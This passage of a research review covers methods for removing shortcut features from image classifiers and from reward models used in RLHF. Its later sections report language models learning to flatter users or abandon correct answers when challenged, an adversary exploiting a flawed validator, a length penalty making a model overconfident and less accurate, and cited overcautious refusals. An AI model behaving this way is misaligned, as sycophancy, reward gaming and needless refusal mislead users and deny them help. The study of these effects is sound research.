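Li and colleagues gave four methods labels for both the background and the co-occurring object in UrbanCars. All three gaps narrowed under every method.

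| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Domain-independent | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| SUBG | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

The gaps overstate these methods' gains because ordinary accuracy fell too. On images where only the background was flipped, standard training scored 82.3%, compared with 80.7% for GroupDRO, 79.0% for DFR and 66.4% for SUBG. Only domain-independent training did better, at 86.8%. Gains were clear on images with both cues flipped, where accuracy rose from 28.4% under standard training to between 44.5% (DFR) and 89.4% (domain-independent training). This pattern fits the additive rule, since an aligned object roughly cancels out a flipped background under standard training.

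SUBG lost the most accuracy because balancing all eight groups left it only 80 training images, ten from each.

Each additional shortcut makes the rarest group much smaller. If k independent shortcuts each match the label in 95% of images, the share of a class with every shortcut flipped is 0.05ᵏ. For classes of 4,000 images, as in UrbanCars, this gives:

| Shortcuts | Groups | Images per class with every shortcut flipped | Class size needed for ten such images |
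|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 | 1,600,000 |

With three shortcuts, at least one class would usually have no images in the rarest group, so SUBG could not balance the groups. The problem is milder when shortcuts tend to occur together. In the earlier variation on UrbanCars, where both cues were flipped in 2.5% of images, the rarest group would have 100 images per class.

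Alavi's experiment with cats, dogs and four shortcuts had 4,000 training images per class, but the rarest groups were almost empty. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with GroupDRO and 43.6% with DFR, compared with 70.9% when Alavi randomised all four cues in the images themselves.

DFR works better with more examples from the rare groups. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) also applied DFR to UrbanCars with labels for both shortcuts, but used labelled validation data, in which all eight groups are equally common. The combined gap was 14.2 points, compared with 45.2 when Li and colleagues retrained on a balanced subset of the training images. Both studies used a ResNet-50, and their standard networks had almost the same combined gap (69.0 and 69.2).

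Other methods keep all the training images and change how much each group counts. Kim and colleagues divide the data so that different groups encourage different shortcuts. In MultiCelebA, for instance, images where gender is aligned and age is flipped encourage a model to use gender, while images with the opposite pattern encourage it to use age. The method minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjusts the weights during training, so that improving on one group does not make the model worse on another. They report the best results among the methods they compared on three datasets with several shortcuts. An earlier workshop paper by Kim, Kang and colleagues, *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning*, treated each group as a separate task for one shared model. Adjusting the weights cannot supply combinations that the training set lacks.

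### Last Layer Ensemble

Editing the cues in training images can create combinations of cues that the training set lacks. Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) for developers who know which types of shortcut are present but have no shortcut labels for individual images. The developer supplies one kind of edit for each shortcut.

Training a single classifier on all the edited images can cause conflicts, because an edit for one cue can strengthen another, as texture edits sometimes did with the carton watermark. LLE therefore keeps the edits separate, much as the best combined correction for text used a separate model for each shortcut:

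1. The developer makes a set of edited images for each shortcut and keeps a set of originals. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds between the two types of car for one set and swapped objects for another.
2. A shared network converts every image into features. Each set has its own final layer, or head, which learns to classify images from that set only.
3. A further classifier uses the same features to predict which kind of edit, if any, an image has undergone.
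4. At test time, the predictions of this edit classifier determine how much each head counts: score(x) = Σ P(d | x) × score_d(x), where d runs over the kinds of edit, including no edit.
5. If the shared network is also learning, LLE stops the gradient from the edit classifier before it reaches that network. Otherwise, the network would learn features for detecting backgrounds and objects, which are the cues that LLE is meant to suppress.

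On UrbanCars, LLE reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was flipped, by 2.7 when the object was flipped, and by 5.9, to 90.8%, when both were flipped. Domain-independent training with both sets of labels did almost as well with both cues flipped (89.4%), but its ordinary accuracy was 7.7 points lower than LLE's.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of LLE to see what each contributed. They ran this test on ImageNet with edits for the watermark, texture and background.

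| Version | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| One head for all edits | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Separate heads, equal weights | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| Full LLE | 6.2 | 10 | 61.2 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

A single head trained on all the edits narrowed every gap, though the background gap only slightly. Conflicts between the edits therefore limited the improvement but did not cause a whac-a-mole effect. Separate, equally weighted heads did much worse on the watermark, probably because the heads trained without watermark edits still responded to it.

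The edit classifier helps most when test images resemble the training edits. Stylized ImageNet is made with the same kind of redrawing as the texture edits, and full LLE had by far the smallest gap there. The single head did better than full LLE on ImageNet-R, whose drawings and cartoons were made by people. The classifier may have no good basis for choosing a head when a shift resembles none of the edits.

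LLE also worked on features from MAE. It narrowed all five gaps while ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same (83.7%).

The main limitation of LLE is that the developer must know the number and types of shortcuts in advance, so the method could not have discovered the carton watermark. Li and colleagues accepted this requirement because training data alone cannot identify a shortcut.

### What training data cannot reveal

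Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved this limit and illustrated it with two cues. Suppose a dataset pools equal numbers of images of coloured digits from two sources. Over the whole dataset, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour matches it 85% of the time. At least two processes could have produced these data:

- The shape is stable and matches the label 75% of the time in both sources. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
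- The colour is stable and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources. The shape matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Once the sources are pooled, each combination of shape, colour and label is as common under one process as under the other. For example, both cues match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images under either process. A method that sees only the images and labels therefore cannot tell which process produced them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any such dataset, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

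They also tested existing methods on a dataset for each case. In the test images, the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the stable cue alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with source labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

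EIIL did well when shape was the stable cue but failed when colour was. Standard training and LfF showed the opposite pattern. Only invariant risk minimisation did well in both cases. It selects features whose relationship to the label is the same in every source, and it required a label for each image's source.

When source labels are missing, Lin and colleagues propose using other information, such as the time or place of each observation, to divide the data into groups between which the unstable cues behave differently. They also derive the conditions under which this method identifies the stable features.

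### Finding shortcuts by how quickly a network learns them

SPARE, from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, assumes that a network picks up shortcuts in its first few passes through the data. For a simple two-layer network, Yang and colleagues show that a cue's early influence on the output grows in proportion to

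t × ‖v‖² × (share of the data where the cue appears with its usual class − share where it appears with the other class),

where t is the training time and ‖v‖ is the size of the cue in the input. With two equal classes and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the difference in brackets is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. For a core feature that appears only with its own class, it is 0.5. The shortcut therefore grows faster if its squared size is more than about 11% larger than that of the core feature.

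Early in training, a network gives different outputs for images with an aligned shortcut and images with a flipped one. SPARE therefore trains a first network for an epoch or two and clusters the images in each class by its output. It then trains a second network, sampling images from small clusters more often. A standard score of how well the clusters separate determines how many clusters to use and how strongly to rebalance them.

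On UrbanCars, SPARE had gaps of 5.3 points for the background, 3.1 for the object and 8.9 for both, with 96.6% ordinary accuracy. The gaps were only slightly larger than LLE's for the same type of network. SPARE needed no edits or list of shortcuts, but it did need a validation set with group labels to decide when to cluster.

Yang and colleagues also suggest why JTT and EIIL amplify shortcuts. Both methods misclassify many exceptions as typical examples, so the group they identify as exceptions is too small and needs a lot of extra weight. If a milder shortcut also predicts the label in that group, the extra weight amplifies it. This could help explain why JTT and EIIL corrected for the two UrbanCars cues so unevenly after two epochs, when the first network relied on both about equally.

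Sebra, from Kappiyath and colleagues, applies their idea of removing images the network has already learned so that it learns one cue at a time. It ranks images instead of sorting them into groups. Sebra removes an image from training once the network gives the correct class a high enough probability, and it gives the most weight to the easiest remaining images. Images probably contain several aligned shortcuts if they are removed early and few if they are removed late.

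Kappiyath and colleagues tested the ranking on UrbanCars, where they could check it against the labels. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.85, compared with 0.12 for a ranking from standard training. Removing the learned images accounted for most of the improvement, raising the correlation to 0.79 without the extra weights.

Sebra then trains a second network using pairs of images from the same class. It pushes apart the features of images with the same rank, which probably share shortcuts, and pulls together those of images with different ranks. The average of the three UrbanCars gaps fell from 31.9 points to 10.6, close to the 10.3 for GroupDRO with labels for both shortcuts. Ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%.

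Sebra also narrowed four gaps on ImageNet without any information about the watermark. The ImageNet-W gap fell from 26.6 to 14.8 points, the carton gap from 40 to 25 and the background gap from 5.5 to 3.2, while the ImageNet-R gap fell by about one point. Ordinary accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 74.9%. These results are good evidence that a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut that nobody has named, although Kappiyath and colleagues assume a small labelled validation set for choosing settings.

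Both methods could fail if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. In Lin and colleagues' second case, colour is both the stable cue and the easier one, so a method that treats early-learned cues as shortcuts would target it for removal.

### Finding shortcuts by region or similarity

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that does not depend on the order of learning. Its first network divides each image into regions and matches each region to a visual concept in a dictionary it builds without labels. On Waterbirds, some of these concepts corresponded to trees or water. A second network learns to classify the images. To choose each training image, CoBalT picks a concept at random, then favours whichever class is rarer among images containing that concept. This makes a concept such as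 trees less useful for predicting the type of bird.

CoBalT's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 80.0% or 76.8%, depending on how Arefin and colleagues chose when to stop training. They compare the higher figure with SPARE's 76.9%. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 1.8 points, so the difference is weak evidence that CoBalT is better. CoBalT assumes that different concepts occupy different parts of an image. Arefin and colleagues suggest this is why it helped less with coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

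*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity between images to correct the features of a pretrained encoder without retraining it. The method starts from pairs of training images with different labels. In UrbanCars, two such images share a background only if exactly one of them has the background that usually goes with the other label, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. The same holds for the object, so 18.1% of pairs share at least one shortcut. Among the 986 pairs that CLIP's image encoder placed closest together, 94.8% shared at least one.

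The method learns a linear transformation W of the features. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j after the transformation, W minimises

average of max(0, sᵢⱼ − a) over close pairs with different labels + average of max(0, b − sᵢⱼ) over distant pairs with the same label,

where a and b are fixed limits. The first term pushes apart images that probably look alike because of a shortcut. The second keeps images of the same class together. Each pair stops affecting the result once it passes its limit. A linear classifier then learns from the transformed features.

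The table compares this method with PRISM, an earlier method that uses a language model to suggest shortcuts and learns a projection that removes them from the features. All results use the same CLIP encoder and a linear classifier. Each score is the lowest accuracy among the groups with that cue flipped.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Background flipped | Object flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
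| No correction | 81.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, shortcuts suggested by a language model | 61.5% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, correct shortcuts supplied | 67.9% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
| Method of Mertia and colleagues | 90.6% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.2% |

PRISM did worse than no correction even when Mertia and colleagues supplied accurate descriptions of both shortcuts. They suggest a whac-a-mole effect. The directions for the two shortcuts overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one may leave part of the other for the classifier to use. But every score fell, including overall accuracy, so PRISM may instead have removed information about the cars, a possibility they also mention.

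How much their own method helps depends on the encoder. In single runs, accuracy with both cues flipped rose from 62.9% to 87.1% with SigLIP, but only from 80.6% to 83.9% with DINOv3, a difference of about two test images. Switching from CLIP to DINOv3 without any correction helped almost as much as correcting CLIP.

The method assumes that a shortcut is responsible when images from different classes look very similar. This may not hold for classes that are hard to tell apart, such as related bird species. The method also needs some training images with flipped cues, because if a shortcut always matched the label, no two images from different classes would share it. SPARE and CoBalT need such images too, because they can only sample exceptions that exist in the training data.

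### PEEL's cycle of editing and testing

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), creates the exceptions by editing images. It also gets around the limit proved by Lin and colleagues by bringing in outside information, namely a judgement about whether each edit preserves what the label refers to. Each round has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The developer lists possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
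2. **Edit.** PEEL applies each kind of edit, and a validator rejects images where the edit seems to have changed the core feature.
3. **Evaluate.** PEEL measures how much each edit changes the current model's score. It keeps the edits that have a significantly larger effect than changes known to be irrelevant.
4. **Audit.** A more reliable check of a random sample of accepted images gives an upper limit on the validator's error rate. PEEL discards any kind of edit whose limit is too high.
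5. **Learn.** The model trains on edited images, with a penalty for changing its prediction when an edit changes the shortcut.

PEEL repeats the cycle until no edit has a larger effect than the irrelevant changes. It measures changes in the score because the other shortcuts can keep the prediction the same when one is edited. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one cue rarely changed the predicted class. A test based only on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The score test found all eight, and worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

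MD-PEEL, a variant of PEEL, produces its own list of possible shortcuts. It compares captions of images that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with captions of images it classifies confidently and correctly. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as a particular kind of background, and PEEL tests them with edits. On UrbanCars, MD-PEEL identified both the background and the co-occurring object as shortcuts.

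The evaluation step needs a suitable comparison. When Alavi compared proposed edits with simple changes such as flips and crops, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. It confirmed none when the comparison was an edit of the same kind, such as replacing one background with another of the same type.

### Exact and generated edits

Worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are hard to compare between papers. JTT scores 33.3% in the paper by Kappiyath and colleagues, 55.8% in the one by Yang and colleagues and 71.2% in Alavi's. Some of this difference comes from training settings, but the papers may also calculate the score differently. Yang and colleagues say they subtract the largest gap from ordinary accuracy. This would give SPARE 87.7%, but they report 76.9%, which may be the lowest accuracy in any of the eight groups. If so, they compared SPARE with the other methods on a stricter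 score.

Alavi ran the following methods with the same type of network and optimiser, averaging three runs of each:

| Method | Group labels? | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 20.0% |
| JTT | yes | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 80.5% |
| DFR | yes | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | no | 88.5% |
| PEEL, exact edits | no | 94.1% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | no | 94.1% |
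| MD-PEEL, generated edits | no | 72.0% |

With exact edits, both versions of PEEL beat every method that used group labels, and MD-PEEL closed all three gaps. But exact edits are possible only because UrbanCars images are assembled from separate parts. In the MD-PEEL test, a language model matched each hypothesis to a ready-made edit for the background, object or watermark. The test showed that the model could choose the right edit from a short list, but did not show whether it could create one.

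When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy fell to 72.0% and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across runs. That is still far higher than with standard training, but about the same as with JTT and well below the accuracy with ShortcutProbe, which needed no edits.

The generator damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of accepted edits. It failed to change the shortcut more often, since only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other.

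Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of images, and an edit is equally likely to change the background's type whether or not it matches. If 14% of edits succeed, the background still matches the label in 82% of images, and the shortcut's strength, measured in log-odds, falls from 2.94 to 1.54. If 43% succeed, the background matches in 56% of images and the strength falls to 0.25. The developer might think the shortcut was covered in both cases, but in the first it would keep about half its strength.

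Generated edits also outperformed standard training on four of the other five benchmarks Alavi used. The exception was CelebA, where the edit that changed a person's gender failed the audit in one run, and no edits remained in the other two.

### Edits that change the label

An edit can also do harm if it changes the image's core feature but not its label, for example by replacing a waterbird with a landbird.

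In Alavi's linear model, a share δ of such edits lowers how often the core feature matches the label from p to p − δ(2p − 1). Let R be the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and let σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) convert it back into a probability. The classifier gets every group right only if the core feature is still stronger than those shortcuts combined, which requires

δ < (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

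Incomplete coverage leaves much less room for mistakes in the edits. For example, if the core feature is right 90% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 85% of the time, the limit on bad edits is (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.80, or about 6%. If the developer covers that shortcut too, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

Alavi tested the effect of bad edits on the watermarked version of Waterbirds by pasting in birds of the wrong class. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. With both shortcuts covered, accuracy was 85.9% when 10% were bad. The penalty for inconsistent predictions made the damage worse because it trained the network to treat birds of different classes as equivalent. Without the penalty, accuracy was 96.9%.

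The limits predicted for this experiment, 10% with the background covered and 50% with both covered, were much too high. Waterbirds make up only about a fifth of the images, so a network with weak evidence tends to predict the more common class. Alavi then added this imbalance to the theory and got limits of 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed. Because this revision was made after seeing the results, the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

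If a shortcut that the edits don't cover predicts the label correctly in every training example, a single mislabelled edit contradicts the core feature but not the shortcut. A classifier that fits every example perfectly must then rely on the shortcut alone. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights, or including one real example with the shortcut flipped, prevents the core feature from losing all its influence.

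The audit removed most of this risk in the bird experiment. Swapping the bird had a large effect on the network's score, so the evaluation step flagged it as a possible shortcut. The audit rejected that edit because all 50 sampled swaps had changed the label. PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

An automatic validator may not be reliable enough to replace that check. Alavi also trained an adversary to find edits that changed the classifier's predictions, and used CLIP as the validator. The adversary learned to paint over the main object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 24.0% (standard deviation 7.9 points), compared with 20.0% under standard training.

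## Reward-model corrections in language-model training

The adversary in Alavi's last experiment searched for and found edits that a flawed validator would accept. Training a language model against a reward model involves a similar search, so the effects of correcting a reward are harder to predict than those of correcting a classifier.

### How a reward model trains a language model

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. They then train a model to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ again converts log-odds into a probability. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

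Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, the version of the language model they started with. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, the best possible result of this training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives a certain kind of answer one time in a thousand. If that kind scores 7 points higher than all others, its odds grow by a factor of e⁷ ≈ 1,100, and the trained model gives it about half the time.

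Correcting a reward model changes which answers score highest, and training then moves the language model toward those answers. A flaw that at first affects few answers can therefore become common. With an image classifier, a flaw that affects one image in a thousand stays rare, because correcting the classifier does not change which photographs people give it.

Developers also use rewards in two simpler ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. It has no separate reward model, but the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward.

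### Why rewards favour length, confidence and agreement

The preference data contain shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues review evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that are longer, express less uncertainty and match the user's beliefs. In two datasets of human preferences, a language model told to prefer longer answers matched about 57% of the human choices.

Length is only partly a shortcut, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Removing every effect of length can therefore remove part of what people value. In one reviewed study, two length corrections more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

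Collecting more data may not solve the problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which preference training picks up an unwanted feature. The feature may be more common in preferred answers, or it may vary together with a feature that people value. Both depend on the kind of data collected, not the amount. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a summary of that work, adds that the problem arises even when every preference label is correct.

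Recent reward models still have these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly, and the models then favoured that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

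These features are also correlated with one another. Language models tend to write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When they instead measured endorsement by a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, they found no reliable link with length. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour confident or flattering ones, although these correlations do not show that it would.

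### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues define a single-feature correction as any change that makes a reward depend less on one named feature. The standard version for length is

corrected reward = original reward − g × length,

where g is the weight on length in the linear formula that best fits the reward on a fixed set of answers. On those answers, the correction reduces the weight on length to zero and leaves the weights on the other listed features unchanged, much as covering a shortcut does in Alavi's additive rule.

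The outcome of a reward correction depends on what happens in training, so Lamparth and colleagues compare a language model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look for changes in true quality and in the average level of any other unwanted feature.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | contaminated success |
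| Stays the same | no effect | bias substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | bias substitution |

The last column counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that raised quality and also reduced flattery would still be a contaminated success under this definition. The label "bias substitution" means only that the second feature's average changed and quality did not improve. It does not show that the language model earned more reward from that feature.

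### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose each answer has a quality, a length and a confidence level, all normally distributed with a variance of 1 in the reference model's answers. The reward is the sum of the three, and β is 1. Training then raises each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the three rewarded features. If a developer removes length from the reward, each feature's average changes by minus its covariance with length.

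The table applies the same correction to four reference models, which differ only in how length relates to the other two features.

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | substitution |
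| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in every row. Every row also uses the same test set, with the same original and corrected reward scores for its answers, so any result calculated from that set must be the same across rows.

In the third row, confidence rises even though its weight in the reward is still 1. Longer answers were less confident in that reference model, so rewarding length had kept confidence down. This resembles the loss of accidental support in a classifier, where errors rise even though the remaining shortcut's weight does not increase.

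Another weakness of many tests is that they check only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but affects training the same way as halving β. A correction often changes the spread of the scores, so it can alter the trained model without changing the reward model's ranking accuracy.

A second theorem shows that measuring the outputs of both trained models is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to those outputs. The method is difficult in practice because the developer needs a good measure of true quality and a list of the unwanted features. It cannot detect changes in unlisted features or changes that leave the average the same.

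The first theorem proves that fixed tests can fail, but not that they are usually uninformative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on a fixed test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Such tests help predict results but cannot guarantee that a correction worked.

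### A length penalty during training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, the language model wrote four answers, and training favoured those that scored above the others. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

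For each value of λ (0, 4 and 8), four models were trained for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. At λ = 8, an answer 34 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter gains 2.7 points.

The researchers measured length on ordinary prompts and the other outcomes on separate tests. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions, and each model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. For sycophancy, the researchers challenged the model's answers and counted how many it changed from correct to wrong. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

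| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
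| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, answers were shorter, stated confidence was higher and TriviaQA accuracy was much lower than without the penalty. Confidence also predicted correctness less well. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the harm, not RLHF in general.

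Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, which fits their definition because confidence rose and their measure of true quality fell. The size of the harm is uncertain because the interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

### Did the reward for confidence cause the change?

Lamparth and colleagues propose that the penalty redirected training toward confidence, which reward models tend to score highly. A simpler explanation is that the language model learned to leave out hedges and reasoning to use fewer tokens. It would then sound more certain and make more mistakes, even if the reward for confidence had no effect.

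The experiment only partly rules this out. The confidence figures are probabilities that the models stated on TriviaQA, so deleting phrases such as "I think" from ordinary answers could not raise them directly. But a terse, assertive style learned in training might carry over to the stated probabilities. Lost reasoning is also a less likely cause of the errors, because a request for an answer and a probability leaves little room for reasoning, but the researchers do not report how long the TriviaQA responses were. The stable MMLU scores fit both explanations, because a multiple-choice answer needs only a single letter.

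Refusals are another possible cause, because a refusal would score as an error and Lamparth and colleagues did not count them. They consider an increase in refusals unlikely, but they also cite work by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty to other models and saw overcautious refusals.

The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounted for 4.

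The stronger penalty also made answers shorter than they were before training. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens on average, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. Setting λ to 4 returned the average length to about its original level, with no significant loss of accuracy. Setting λ to 8 cut it to 22 tokens below that level, which suggests that the penalty was too strong, whether or not confidence played a role. Neither setting significantly improved accuracy on TriviaQA or MMLU.

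Lamparth and colleagues propose, but did not run, a direct test that would compare equally long answers to the same prompt and check whether the more confident ones earned higher rewards. Their experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice exam does not detect. It is weaker evidence that the language model replaced one source of reward with another. The experiment also covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

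### Removing bias directions from reward models

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the score, Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal features. For length, they took pairs of correct answers to the same maths problem, one short and one long, and averaged the features of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction replaces the features h with

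h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets its strength. At α = 1, the new features contain nothing along that direction.

The correction worked well for biases involving length and expressions of uncertainty, and it reduced bias based on an answer's position in a list for three of the five reward models. The length results also showed that some developers had already overcorrected. The oldest model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

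The same edit could help one reward model and harm another. Fein and colleagues removed directions linked to stated confidence, then measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model favoured and whether that model had the answer right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Applying the edit at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

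The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to correct. Removing its direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues conclude that this bias overlaps with useful information in the reward model. If so, the result is an overcorrection rather than a shift to another bias.

They checked for some side effects. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a fixed test set for general evaluation of reward models, was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. Their statistical test could rule out only a loss of 5 points or more. In a test closer to real use, they had the length-corrected reward models choose the best of 64 answers. With length taken into account, the chosen answers won more often than those chosen without the correction for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, they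 won only 46.2% of comparisons.

Fein and colleagues did not measure whether the answers chosen in the best-of-64 test were more confident or more flattering, and they did not train a language model against the corrected rewards. The edits could therefore have caused substitution that they did not detect.

Lamparth and colleagues used the same setup to test another published length correction, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues. This correction fits a curve relating reward to length across many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. The average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models, the bias reversed from favouring long answers to favouring short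 ones.

The effects on the chosen answers were small. Win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. A correction can therefore pass the test it was designed for and still fail in use. The researchers tracked only length, so the results do not show a shift to another feature. They also used a single correction strength rather than tuning it for each reward model.

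### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting rewards or preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish success under their definition.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but changes in other features were not fully measured | 12 |
| The effect of the correction on quality was not isolated or measured | 13 |

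For two of the five failures, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. In another, researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The resulting language model's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. A judge model ranked these answers worse than the uncorrected model's in 45% of comparisons and better in 25%. None of the five works measured other unwanted features in the trained model's outputs, so the failures could be either substitution or overcorrection.

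For the same reason, the twelve positive results are weak evidence against substitution. A few of those works tracked length or refusals, but none of the 30 works measured the trained model's confidence.

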